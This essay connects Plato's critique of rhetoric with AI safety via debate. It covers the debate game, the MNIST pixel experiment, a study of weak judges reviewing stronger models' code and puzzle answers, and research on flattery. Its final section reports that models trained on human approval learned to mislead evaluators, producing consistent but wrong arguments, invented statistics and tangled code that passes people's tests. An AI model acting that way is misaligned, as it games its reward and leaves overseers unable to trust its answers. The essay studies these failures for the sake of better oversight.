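# The ancient quarrel between rhetoric and philosophy, and AI oversight by debate

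## Persuasion in Athens and the proposal to train AI by debate

The ancient quarrel between rhetoric and philosophy is a dispute over whether skill in persuasion has anything to do with truth. It took shape in Athens in the fifth and fourth centuries BC, when Plato accused the teachers of public speaking of training people to win over crowds without teaching them anything. Aristotle, Plato's student, replied that truth is naturally the stronger side and that a sound art of speaking serves it. Some artificial intelligence (AI) safety research now depends on a similar belief. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI systems by having them argue a question in front of a human judge, who may know far less than either, and rewarding whichever one the judge prefers. The method works only if the truthful side tends to win.

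### Athens and its teachers of speaking

Athens in this period was a direct democracy. Adult male citizens, a minority of a population that included many slaves and resident foreigners, debated and voted on laws, treaties and wars in an open-air Assembly of thousands. Officials drew court jurors by lot from a yearly panel of 6,000 citizens over thirty, and seated 201 or 401 for a private lawsuit and 501 or more for most public prosecutions. No professional judge instructed them in the law. Each side made a set speech, and the jurors then voted without deliberating. Litigants had to present their own cases, as Gary McCarron stresses in a lecture on Plato's dialogue *Gorgias*, though a man with money could buy a speech and memorize it. A litigant could lose his property, his citizenship and sometimes his life. In 399 BC such a jury condemned Socrates, Plato's teacher, to death.

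These institutions created a demand for instruction. Before then, according to Philosophy Now's *Back to the Sophists*, a young man learned public life from an older man of his own rank. The sophists, who travelled from city to city, offered the same preparation for a fee. Protagoras came from Abdera in northern Greece, and Gorgias from Leontini in Sicily. Gorgias dazzled the Athenians with his style when he visited in 427 BC. Some sophists grew rich, and many Greeks thought it was corrupt to take money for wisdom.

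Isocrates, who opened a school in Athens around 390 BC, belongs to neither side of the quarrel. He taught political speaking and writing, attacked the sophists in print, and called what he taught *philosophia*. He justified the name by arguing that human beings cannot have certain knowledge of what to do or say, so the wise man is the one whose judgment usually finds the best course. Plato reserved the word for the pursuit of stable knowledge. The quarrel was therefore partly about who could call himself a philosopher, and the modern meaning of the word follows Plato's.

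That victory also shapes the evidence. Only scattered sentences from Protagoras's books survive, along with two complete short speeches by Gorgias. The speeches complicate Gorgias's image as a man who boasted that words can do anything. In the *Encomium of Helen* he describes speech as a nearly irresistible force, but in the *Defence of Palamedes* an innocent man on trial complains that speeches cannot make the truth plain to listeners, and that his case would be easy if they could. For most of the rest, readers depend on Plato, who put the sophists into his dialogues as characters for Socrates to refute, and on Aristotle, who defined the sophist as a man who makes money from apparent wisdom. Since the nineteenth century, some scholars have tried to restore the sophists' reputation. Clark and Bringsjord (2024), in *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents*, think the hostile view is largely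 right, and point out that even Michael Gagarin, who denies that persuasion was the sophists' main aim, grants that it was one of their aims. That concession is weak support for the hostile view, since almost every public speaker aims to persuade.

Scholars cite these texts by page numbers that are the same in every translation. Plato's come from the edition that Henri Estienne (in Latin, Stephanus) printed in 1578, with the letters a to e marking parts of a page, as in *Gorgias* 454e. Aristotle's come from Immanuel Bekker's Berlin edition of 1831, so *Rhetoric* 1355a21 means page 1355, left-hand column, line 21.

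### The vocabulary of the quarrel

Rhetoric is the art of persuading an audience by speech, above all in courts and assemblies. Classicists disagree about whether Plato coined the Greek word, *rhētorikē*. Aristotle defined rhetoric more narrowly, as "the faculty of observing in any given case the available means of persuasion" (quoted in *Treating Research Writing*, 2020). By this definition, an orator can practise the art well and still lose the vote, just as a good doctor can lose a patient.

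Dialectic is reasoning by short question and answer, in which each step needs the other party's agreement. Socrates practised it in conversation with one person at a time. It differs from rhetoric partly because the listener can interrupt. A juror hears a whole speech before voting on it, while a partner in dialectic can reject any single step. Eristic also proceeds by question and answer, but the person doing it argues only to win and will use anything that resembles a proof. In Plato's *Euthydemus*, two brothers undertake to refute whatever anyone says, true or false. In its neutral sense, "sophist" meant a paid teacher of speaking and public success, but in Plato and Aristotle it means someone who trades in apparent wisdom, and the word is still an insult in modern English.

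The phrase "ancient quarrel" comes from the *Republic* (607b), where Socrates, having banned most poetry from his ideal city, mentions an ancient quarrel between philosophy and poetry. Later writers extended the phrase to rhetoric. Plato gives them some support, since in the *Gorgias* (502c–d) Socrates treats poetry as a kind of public speaking with music and metre added. Cicero, the Roman orator, gives a different account of how philosophy and rhetoric split in *De oratore* (III.60–61), which he finished in 55 BC. His spokesman Crassus holds that thinking well and speaking well were once a single study, and blames Socrates for separating them. Crassus complains that this divorced the tongue from the heart and left one set of teachers for thinking and another for speaking.

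### Training on human approval

AI developers met the problem of the unqualified judge while training language models, the programs behind chatbots, partly on human approval. Typically, a person compares two outputs and marks the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to predict what people will prefer, and the developers adjust the first model so that its outputs score higher on that prediction. A major advantage of this method is that nobody has to define a good answer or be able to produce one. Irving and his co-authors give the example of a simulated robot doing a backflip. Few people could program the movement, but anyone can see whether the robot has done it.

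The training rewards whatever wins people's approval, and approval tracks correctness only as far as people can tell a correct answer from a plausible one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in the quantitative social sciences. A supervisor who reads the finished paper sees fluent prose and tidy tables, but might have to redo much of the project to find out whether the agent handled the data properly. This is an example of what researchers call scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot check unaided. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes this problem as growing, because the tasks people give AI keep getting more complex and people do not get better at judging them.

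### The debate game

Debate is an attempt to strengthen the judge by giving the system under scrutiny an opponent. In its simplest version the game has five parts:

1. Two agents receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be identical.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. A possible instruction is to choose the agent who "said the most useful true thing".
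5. The game is zero-sum, so that one agent's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each agent to raise its own chance of winning.

The two agents can be copies of one model that trains by playing against itself, the technique that had recently produced superhuman programs for Go and chess. After training, the developer can stop the game after the second step and use the answer. Because judges' time is expensive, Irving and colleagues also suggest training another model to predict human verdicts and letting it decide most debates.

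The proposal's running example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards it. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Because the judge's opinion has flipped at each step, the debate continues, even if the judge feels certain, until one agent concludes that nothing more it could say would change the verdict and gives up. The agents also may not change their answers. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bob's objection to her original answer has succeeded.

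A debate therefore follows a single path through all the possible arguments on the question. Irving and colleagues argue that this path can stand in for the rest because each agent steers toward the point where the other is weakest. The proposal depends on their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they present as a hypothesis to test by experiment in each setting. If it holds, they hope that at equilibrium, where neither agent can do better by changing its strategy alone, both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on the same mechanism, in which training may make a system honest if the rules of the game reward honesty.

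The theoretical support for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. The judge, *H*, can do only a modest amount of computation and must answer a question *q*. Working alone, the judge can settle P, the class of problems that can be solved quickly. A judge who checks a proposed answer *x* can settle NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be verified quickly. In symbols, this is ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), meaning "there is an *x* that the judge accepts". An opponent changes the formula to ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), meaning that there is an *x* the judge still accepts after every possible reply *y*. Each further round extends the formula in the same way. When the number of rounds may grow with the length of the question, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of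 memory, however long the computation takes.

For example, suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below some enormous number. Bob makes her state the count for the lower half of the range, which also fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the two counts must be false, and Bob points to a false one. Alice then has to split that half in the same way, and so on. If the original number has *n* binary digits, about *n* rounds reduce the dispute to a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. With some addition, some subtraction and one easy test, the judge can catch a lie about a quantity far too large to compute by hand. The proof assumes that both agents play perfectly and that the judge makes no mistakes in this small task. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

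"AI safety via debate" also makes a more intuitive comparison, with Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good, but can ask another copy of the program for the best countermove, then for the reply to that, and so on until the game ends and the novice can count the score. The comparison makes debate seem easier to judge than it is, because the rules of Go determine who has won, while no such rules settle an argument about economic policy.

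The paper also compares the game with a trial, in which experts explain technical matters to jurors who know nothing about them. OpenAI's public announcement of the work, *AI safety via debate* (2018), repeats the comparison. The game differs from a trial in equally important ways. A lawyer has to argue the client's side, whereas a debating agent picks its own answer and may agree with its opponent, so no one has to defend a falsehood. A debating agent can also win by exposing one flaw in one of its opponent's arguments, even if the others stand. The judge should also reward an agent for showing that a question is too hard to settle, because otherwise hard questions would produce confident wrong answers.

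### The digit experiment

In 2018 language models were too weak to debate usefully in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Their judge was an image-recognition program trained to identify a digit from a few inked pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when given six pixels chosen at random, and 48.2% of the time when given four.

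Both debaters saw the whole image. One had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. Each named its digit, then they took turns revealing one pixel at a time, and the side whose digit the judge rated more likely won. A search program chose the debaters' moves without any training, trying 10,000 continuations before each move and checking how the judge would rate them. For every image, the experimenters tested all nine false digits and counted a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. The honest side still won on 88.9% of images when six pixels were revealed and 85.2% when four were.

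Those figures depended on the liar having to name a digit in advance. Without that rule, the liar won if the judge ended up with any wrong digit, and the honest side's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. In the worst case, with four pixels and the honest side moving first, it was 51.0%, hardly better than with random pixels. Requiring the liar to commit to a digit helped the honest side more than two extra pixels did. The successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to another rule, which let debaters reveal only inked pixels, so an honest debater could not show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would need ink.

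The result is encouraging but narrow. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not show false ones, and they knew exactly how their judge would react. OpenAI's team also played a game with people, in which two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see, and each could reveal a single pixel. If the honest player mentioned the cat's green eye, the liar had to claim it was a blade of grass, and then explain why there was no green above or below it. Irving and colleagues found it "extremely difficult to lie", but they played these games informally among colleagues and published no counts.

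The digit experiment compared debate with randomly chosen pixels, a generous comparison because nobody chose those pixels to mislead. Later experiments usually use a stricter comparison called consultancy, in which a single AI argues to the judge for either the right or the wrong answer, with no opponent. If judges do as well with a consultant as with a debate, the opponent has added nothing. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* adds a control by recording what judges believe before the debate starts, since a judge who already knew the answer would make any method look good.

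### Language models as sophists

Several recent writers have connected the Greek quarrel with AI, though most had chatbots or recommendation algorithms in mind. Clark and Bringsjord write that AI has "resurrected" the sophists. They define sophistry as offering an argument to persuade while knowing that its logic is, or may well be, invalid or that a premise may be false. Their main example is the "lying machine", a program that Clark described in 2010. It stores what it takes to be true about the world separately from its estimate of what its audience believes, and uses a psychological theory of common reasoning errors to pick arguments that people will accept.

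The argument in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) does not depend on such intent. They call a language model a sophist in the sense of *Gorgias* 454e–455a, where Socrates separates persuasion that produces belief from teaching that produces knowledge, and they specify that the word describes the model's function, not its character. They argue that reasons improve when they have to survive someone who wants them to fail, and that a model trained on approval tends to take its user's side, so the conversation looks like a dialogue but lacks a second voice. They label this part of the paper an interpretive conjecture and look to human communities for the missing scrutiny, whereas debate would get it from another machine.

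Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, argues that the algorithms behind social media and shopping sites have automated much of rhetoric, and recalls Plato's comparison of rhetoric to cookery, which pleases without necessarily nourishing. He wants AI assistants to act like philosophy tutors, who raise questions and leave students to answer them, though he concedes that sophists can ask questions too. McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, sees the chief danger as a few powerful actors coming to dominate what he calls the "marketplace of arguments". TIME's *What Socrates Can Teach Us About AI* calls the sophists the bullshitters of their day and argues for regulation.

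Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues come closest to oversight by debate in *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*. They built DebateGPT, a language model that trains by debating itself, and used dialectic as their framework. An algorithm, with no human judge, scores each party using methods from the study of networks. As part of their reasoning, they discuss the theory, which they trace to the twentieth-century scholars Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca, that a good argument is one that persuades its audience. They observe that this standard can quickly decay into sophistry, and that its defenders reply by specifying a particularly rational audience.

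The 2018 debate game also rewards the argument that persuades the judge. Like that judge, an Athenian jury had to decide a matter it had not witnessed by listening to speakers who wanted to win. Unlike the Greeks, researchers can choose questions whose answers they already know, such as which digit is in an image, and count how often the judge gets it right. They are studying the question that Plato and Aristotle disputed, which is under what conditions the better argument wins.

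## Persuading and teaching

Plato's argument that orators do not teach runs from 452e to 459c of the *Gorgias* (Plato, 1925, in W. R. M. Lamb's translation). Socrates is questioning Gorgias in front of listeners who may become his pupils, so Gorgias has a reason to make his subject sound grand. He defines it as the ability to persuade jurors, councillors and the Assembly, and promises that whoever has it will make the doctor his slave. Socrates then leads him through these steps:

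1. Rhetoric produces persuasion, and that is its whole business.
2. Teaching also persuades. Someone who teaches arithmetic convinces the pupil of it.
3. A belief can be true or false, but there is no false knowledge. Believing something is therefore different from having learned it, and there are two kinds of persuasion. One leaves the hearer with belief alone, and the other leaves knowledge.
4. A speaker cannot teach a large crowd about important matters in a short time.
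5. The orator in a court or assembly therefore produces belief without knowledge.
6. Gorgias claims that an orator would beat a doctor if both spoke before the Assembly to win the post of city physician. He admits that this holds only among people who know no medicine.
7. So a man who does not know convinces the ignorant better than a man who does. The orator can do without the truth, as long as he has found "some device of persuasion" that makes him look better informed than the experts.

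Gorgias is not embarrassed by the last step. He asks whether it isn't very convenient to match the professionals by learning only one art. The historical Gorgias might have agreed with much of this. Barney's *Gorgias' Defense* points out that Gorgias's *Encomium of Helen* already connects the power of speech with the listeners' lack of knowledge, and suggests that Plato took over Gorgias's own account and reversed its evaluation.

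### Testing the steps

The distinction between belief and knowledge is the safest step, but it proves little about any particular audience. Knowledge cannot be false because people stop calling something knowledge once they learn it is false. Physicians who learned from their teachers that bleeding cures fevers thought they knew it. A listener cannot use the distinction to tell whether he has belief or knowledge. An observer who checks a jury's verdicts against the facts can separate the true beliefs from the false ones, but cannot tell which of the true ones are knowledge.

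The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which Gorgias concedes without objection. Plato names three difficulties at 455a: the time is short, the audience is large and the matters are important. The time limit was real, since Athenian courts timed speeches with a water clock, but it does not seem essential. A speaker with a week instead of an hour could still fail to teach listeners who cannot stop him to ask a question. Audience size matters for a similar reason. A lecturer can explain a simple point to five hundred people as easily as to five, but cannot find out which of the five hundred failed to understand it.

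Socrates' premise that a speaker cannot teach a crowd about important matters in a short time is plausible for a whole case but false for many of the single steps that make it up. The obstacle is how much there is to explain, more than how important it is. A speaker can show a jury in a minute that an opponent's accounts do not add up, and the jurors then know this as a pupil knows arithmetic, which is Socrates' own example of teaching.

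Debate between AI systems is meant to take advantage of this by reducing a large question to a small one. In Irving and colleagues' prime-counting example, once the judge has tested the last number, it knows that Alice has made a false claim. Her original total could still be true, because she could have divided it up badly. The judge concludes that the total was false by assuming that a competent player with a true total would never need a false count. So the judge learns the last step, but accepts the rest because it trusts the rules and the players' skill.

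Gorgias offers thin evidence that an orator is more convincing than a doctor, and Socrates reaches his final step only by supposing it. Gorgias says he has often visited patients with his brother, a doctor, and persuaded them to accept medicine or surgery when the doctor could not. In those cases the doctor had already chosen the treatment, so Gorgias's persuasion put an expert's judgment into effect. The contest before the Assembly is imaginary, and it pits a trained speaker against an untrained one. We therefore cannot infer from it what happens between speakers of equal skill, as when a model debates a copy of itself. The argument still supports a conditional claim, that if a way of speaking persuades people who cannot tell whether what is said is true, its success with them is no evidence of truth.

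### Jurors who are right without knowing

Plato returned to the jury in the *Theaetetus*, a dialogue about what knowledge is. Theaetetus, a young mathematician, proposes that knowledge is true belief, and Socrates answers with an example (201a–c). Suppose thieves robbed a man and nobody else saw it. No speaker is clever enough to teach the jurors what happened in the time the water clock allows, but a speaker can persuade them. If they reach the right verdict, they have a true belief, based on hearsay, about something only an eyewitness could know. Knowledge therefore cannot be the same as true belief.

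The example seems to give two incompatible reasons for the jurors' ignorance. Myles Burnyeat, a historian of ancient philosophy, noticed that the remark about the clock implies that the jurors could know if they had more time, whereas the remark about the eyewitness implies that they could not, however long they had. Nawar (2013), in *Knowledge and True Belief at Theaetetus 201a–c*, reviews the replies. Jonathan Barnes held that the conditions for knowledge vary with the kind of truth, so that some truths require seeing and others do not. Nawar agrees but finds the position arbitrary unless something connects the kinds. James Stramel read the passage as offering two routes to knowledge, either of which is enough.

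Nawar proposes that a person who knows something gets it right through his own ability. An eyewitness does this, and so does a pupil, since Plato describes learning as the pupil's own work even when a teacher is asking the questions. A persuaded juror does not, because his belief comes from the speaker's ability. Nawar compares persuasion, as Plato conceives it, with hypnosis. If a hypnotist makes someone believe that the solar system has fifteen planets, the hypnotist's ability explains the belief.

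One objection is that jurors are not hypnotized, since they hear two opposed speeches and compare them. Nawar grants that by modern standards a juror who weighs evidence is using his own abilities. He answers that Plato saw Athenian juries as mobs, and that their procedure left no room for detailed questioning or shared deliberation. The claim about procedure is a little too strong, since litigants could question each other, as Socrates questions his accuser Meletus in Plato's *Apology*, though the jurors themselves had to sit and listen.

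Another reading puts the fault in the testimony itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus* connects the passage with doubts about how reliable knowledge based on testimony can be, and Nawar thinks Stramel saw the problem the same way. The choice between these readings affects how much of Plato's charge applies to debate, because an unreliable judge would be useless for training AI, while a passive judge might be acceptable if the verdicts were still right.

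### What a reward signal needs

A judge in debate training can meet a lower standard than the one Socrates sets for a juror. The developer needs a signal that rewards the side that is right, and a correct verdict provides it whether or not the judge understands the reasons. The image classifier that judged the digit experiment understood nothing. The jurors of the *Theaetetus*, who are right without knowing, would also have been adequate judges in that one case. Plato's charge is therefore a strong objection to calling the orator a teacher, but a weak one to using the verdict as a reward.

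Training requires a long series of verdicts that track the truth, meaning that the judge would have ruled differently if the answer had been wrong. Being right most of the time is not enough. If a model solves 74% of its problems, a judge that approves every answer is right 74% of the time and rewards every mistake the model makes. Each of its correct verdicts is a true belief, but the verdicts carry no information about which answers are correct.

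A reward signal therefore requires something stronger than true belief and weaker than knowledge. Plato's argument shows why this is hard to get, since a persuasive device that works on people who do not know the answer works for a false answer as well as for a true one. The difficulty is greatest on questions nobody can answer, which is also where oversight matters most. The developer cannot count the judge's errors on those questions and has to rely on a method that worked on others.

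### Debate on code and puzzles

The closest modern test of these ideas is *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which studies whether debate helps a weaker model decide if a stronger model's answer is correct. The judges could see the whole problem and answer, with no evidence hidden, so the difficulty lay in working out whether the answer was right.

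One model, the proposer, wrote a solution. Another copy of it, the critic, read the solution and said whether it agreed. Both then made two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model from the same company, the judge, ruled the solution correct or incorrect. Neither model had to argue against its own assessment. In consultancy, the same proposer defended the same solution alone. In shorter versions without speeches, the judge saw either the solution alone or the solution and the critic's opening assessment.

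The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. A program is correct if it passes hidden tests, and a puzzle answer is correct if it matches the solution exactly. In all five pairs of debater and judge, the debater was better at the tasks. The gap ranged from under nine percentage points for Qwen3.5-122B and its judge on code to 50 for Gemini on the puzzles, where the debater solved 62.5% alone and the judge 12.5%.

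The main measure was macro-F1, which gives a low score to a judge that approves everything. For the label "incorrect", F1 combines the share of answers given that label that were actually incorrect with the share of incorrect answers that were given it. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" equally, however many answers of each kind there are. A judge that approves every answer from a model that is right 74% of the time scores only about 0.42.

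| Debater and judge | Task | Judge's errors, solution only | Critic's errors | Judge's errors, full debate | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy | Judge checked the answer, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 21.7% | 10.7% | 12.1% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 24.2% | 9.1% | 8.3% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
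| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 37.0% | 21.9% | 19.3% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 16.7% | 20.3% | 16.9% | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 25.1% | 23.7% | 22.4% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in three pairs and had no measurable effect in two, although with these sample sizes Elasky and colleagues could have missed a gain of three to five points. Where it helped, it mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong answers. Consultancy made judges more willing to agree with the proposer, whether it was right or wrong. Adding a critic cut the share of cases in which the judge endorsed a wrong answer by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as few correct answers as before. Endorsing wrong answers is the more important error in training because it rewards the model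 for giving them.

Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to two conditions. The critic has to classify answers better than the judge does from the solution alone, and the judge has to treat what the critic says as "claims to verify rather than testimony to summarize". Both conditions held in the three pairs where debate succeeded, and both failed in the other two. Every debater model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, including those in the two pairs where debate failed, so that advantage does not explain the split.

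In one of their transcripts, a judge checks a critic's argument independently. The task was to build a tree, a branching diagram of *n* points, so that the sizes of all its branches add up to a given total. The proposer's program accepted any total from *n* upwards. A judge without a critic ran the sample inputs and one trivial case, found nothing wrong and approved the program. The critic argued that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, reached when every other point hangs directly from one root. The judge worked this out again, then made up a three-point input that neither debater had suggested. The smallest possible total for three points is 5, and the judge saw the program accept a smaller one.

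In a transcript from the gpt-oss pair, the critic also correctly objected that the program fails when the input is zero. The program prints 4, but the correct output is 1. The judge drew up a table of checks that listed a special rule for zero, which the program did not have. The judge then dismissed the objection and approved the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

### More speeches, better judges

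The critic's opening assessment accounted for the whole gain. In the three successful pairs, judges who saw only the solution and that assessment gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time as judges who saw the full debate. Rebuttals neither helped nor hurt. In preliminary runs, letting the judge ask questions between rounds made no significant difference either. More one-sided advocacy did not replace the critic. On code, a second consultant defending its own separate answer gave no detectable gain with the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one worse.

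If Plato's time limit were what prevents teaching, longer exchanges should have helped, but on these tasks they did not. The judge benefited from having one specific thing to check. This finding fits the *Theaetetus* less well, because the jurors there could not look at the robbery, however precisely a speaker told them where to look. A judge with the program can always go through the code again. Elasky and colleagues trained no models and measured only verdicts, so rebuttals might still improve the debaters in training.

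Debate's advantage over consultancy on the same code transcripts fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 when the judge was as strong as the debaters, because the stronger judge did much better without a critic. Socrates similarly said that the orator has no advantage among people who know. The critic is more like the doctor than the orator, though, because it knows more than the judge, and a judge who already knows has less to gain from it.

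Part of debate's original advantage also came from the wording of the judge's instructions. Instructions to distrust the proposer and construct its own test sometimes led the smaller judge to invent bugs in correct programs. Simpler instructions improved its performance in consultancy and reduced the gain from debate to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the sounder estimate for that pair. With both the simpler instructions and the stronger judge, the gain was 1.9 points, which was not significant. The simpler instructions made the gpt-oss judge worse, so the better wording depends on the judge.

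### Where the comparison is loose

A judge that checks a claim resembles Plato's pupil, and Nawar's reading fits particularly well, since the verdict then depends on the judge's own ability. But checking did not produce knowledge in Plato's sense. The Opus judge made its own check in every reviewed case and still got about a fifth of the puzzles wrong. Not every check is real, either. Claude Opus, the AI model that labelled the transcripts for signs of checking, called the first judge's approval of the tree program "verification theater". No human reviewed its labels, and the rates in the table cover only correct verdicts.

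Testimony matches persuasion even less closely. Plato's persuaded juror ends up believing what the speaker wants him to believe. The gpt-oss judge received a correct objection and summarized it but kept the opposite conclusion, so the critic neither persuaded nor taught it.

It is also unclear how much the checking contributed. In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 after a debate came within three points of the critic's. A judge that copied the critic would have done about as well, which would have been good enough for a reward signal. Copying would have hurt the gpt-oss judge, whose critic was wrong more often than the judge was alone. Because the two conditions were either both met or both unmet in all five pairs, the experiment cannot show what happens when a passive judge hears a good critic. Elasky and colleagues describe their explanation as a hypothesis that fits a small set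 of cases.

The largest difference is that Gorgias offered to teach speakers to win over audiences who could not judge what they heard, whereas these critics had no training in winning over their judge and were free to agree with the proposer. They are closer to doctors who sometimes misdiagnose than to trained orators. They mostly erred by endorsing wrong answers, though they also invented objections to correct programs in 3 to 11% of the code debates.

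## Flattery: when approval shapes the speaker

Plato's argument about belief and knowledge concerns a speaker's audience. He also charged that a speaker who depends on the audience's approval learns to say what it already likes, and may end up unable to say anything else. Researchers who train AI models on a judge's approval run into a similar problem.

### Crafts and knacks

After Gorgias contradicts himself, his young follower Polus takes over the argument (462b) and asks what sort of art Socrates thinks rhetoric is. Socrates answers that it is no art at all. He calls it an *empeiria*, something a person picks up by experience. Lamb translates the word as "habitude", and many later translators use "knack". Socrates says that rhetoric, like cookery, is a knack for producing a kind of pleasure.

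For Plato, an art or craft (*technē*) must aim at the good of whatever it treats, and its practitioner must be able to explain what that thing is like and why the treatment works. A doctor meets both requirements, whereas a cook aims at the diner's enjoyment and learns what diners enjoy by feeding them. Socrates calls such practices flattery and divides them into four branches, each a counterfeit of a real craft.

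| | Builds and maintains good condition | Corrects what has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Craft for the body | Gymnastics | Medicine |
| Its imitation | Cosmetics | Cookery |
| Craft for the soul | Legislation | Justice |
| Its imitation | Sophistry | Rhetoric |

The column headings follow a common reading. Socrates says only that the crafts in each pair overlap and differ. He states the analogy "like a geometer", as a proportion in which rhetoric is to justice as cookery is to medicine. Cosmetics is the clearest example of how an imitation succeeds. Make-up gives a face the colour that exercise would have given, and many people look fit but are not, though only a doctor or a trainer would notice (464a). Socrates adds that if the body judged food by the pleasure it got, nobody could tell medicine from cookery.

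A practice can meet one of Socrates' two requirements for a craft without meeting the other. A village healer may have a remedy that works and not know why, while a food company may be able to explain exactly why people cannot stop eating its crisps. Socrates would call neither a craft, because the healer can't explain the remedy and the company doesn't aim at its customers' good. The fault in the aim matters more for AI training. A system that reliably gave good answers would be useful even if it couldn't explain them, but a dishonest system would be more dangerous if it understood why people believe it.

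Polus objects that orators are the most powerful men in their cities and can have anyone killed or exiled. Socrates replies that they do whatever seems best to them, which is not power if they do not know what is good (466b–e). Callicles, an ambitious Athenian, later takes over from Polus. Socrates tells him that he changes his position whenever the Assembly disagrees with him (481d–e), and that a man who wants influence over the people has to become like them, because imitating them is not enough (513a–c).

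### The keeper and the beast

In the *Republic* (492a–493c) Socrates says that the greatest sophist is the public, not the private teachers whom people wrongly blame for corrupting the young. When a crowd in an assembly, a court or a theatre roars its praise and blame, a young man is swept along and comes to share its view of what is honourable. If the crowd cannot persuade someone, it punishes him with fines, loss of civic rights or death. The paid sophists merely teach the public's opinions and call this wisdom.

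Socrates compares such a teacher to the keeper of a large, strong animal. By living with it, the keeper learns how to approach it, what makes it dangerous, what its cries mean and which sounds calm or enrage it. He then organizes this experience into a system and begins to teach it. He does not know which of the animal's desires are good or bad. He calls whatever pleases it "good" and whatever annoys it "bad", and has no other way to explain what the words mean.

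Training on a judge's approval follows much the same procedure. The model produces several answers to one question, and the judge scores each of them. The training program compares each score with the average for that question, then adjusts the model to make answers like the better-scoring ones more likely, repeating this over many thousands of questions. Nothing in the process records why an answer scored well, so if the judge likes long answers, training rewards length as well as sound reasoning. The judge's score is the answer's real quality plus the judge's error, and training can raise the score by increasing either one. Developers who train a second model to predict human preferences go a step further and turn those preferences into a system, as the keeper did with the animal's moods.

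A trained model can also pick up the judge's opinions, as the sophists picked up the public's. According to *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), the errors that carry over from an AI judge are systematic rejections of correct answers. When several judges share a doubt, the model trained on their verdicts learns to refuse, and combining the judges into a jury does not fix this.

The comparison fails in some respects. The animal's cries reveal only what it likes, but a competent judge often approves an answer because it is correct. A model that learns to please the judge therefore also learns something about the subject, at least for a while. A model trained this way on mathematics can give reasons for its answers, which Plato's cook cannot, though training also shapes those reasons to please the judge, who reads them too. Developers, unlike the keeper, can use questions with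 known answers to check whether what pleases the judge is right.

### Wrong answers that convince people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made this check with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human approval, on two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. Evaluators judged outputs from before and after the training on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version had produced them. The 35 people who judged the reading answers had three minutes for each question, and the ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes for each and could run them.

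For the reading task, the experimenters tried two sources of reward. One imitated evaluators' verdicts on arguments about similar passages, and the other imitated the choices of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website where people pick the better of two chatbot replies. For programming, they gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest tests available, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

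| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

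Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the first reward, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase comes from wrong answers that had become more convincing. Before training, the reading model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented statistics looked authoritative. Wrong programs now tended to pass all the tests evaluators wrote, and their code was more tangled, which made people rely on those tests even more.

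Wen and colleagues call this "U-sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended". Clark and Bringsjord's definition requires a sophist to know that an argument may be bad, but here the reward was enough to make the model mislead people without anyone intending it. A control experiment that rewarded real correctness instead supports that explanation, because the model improved at the task and misled people far less often. The human evaluators had no part in the training, so what the models learned from an imitation of human judgment also worked on people.

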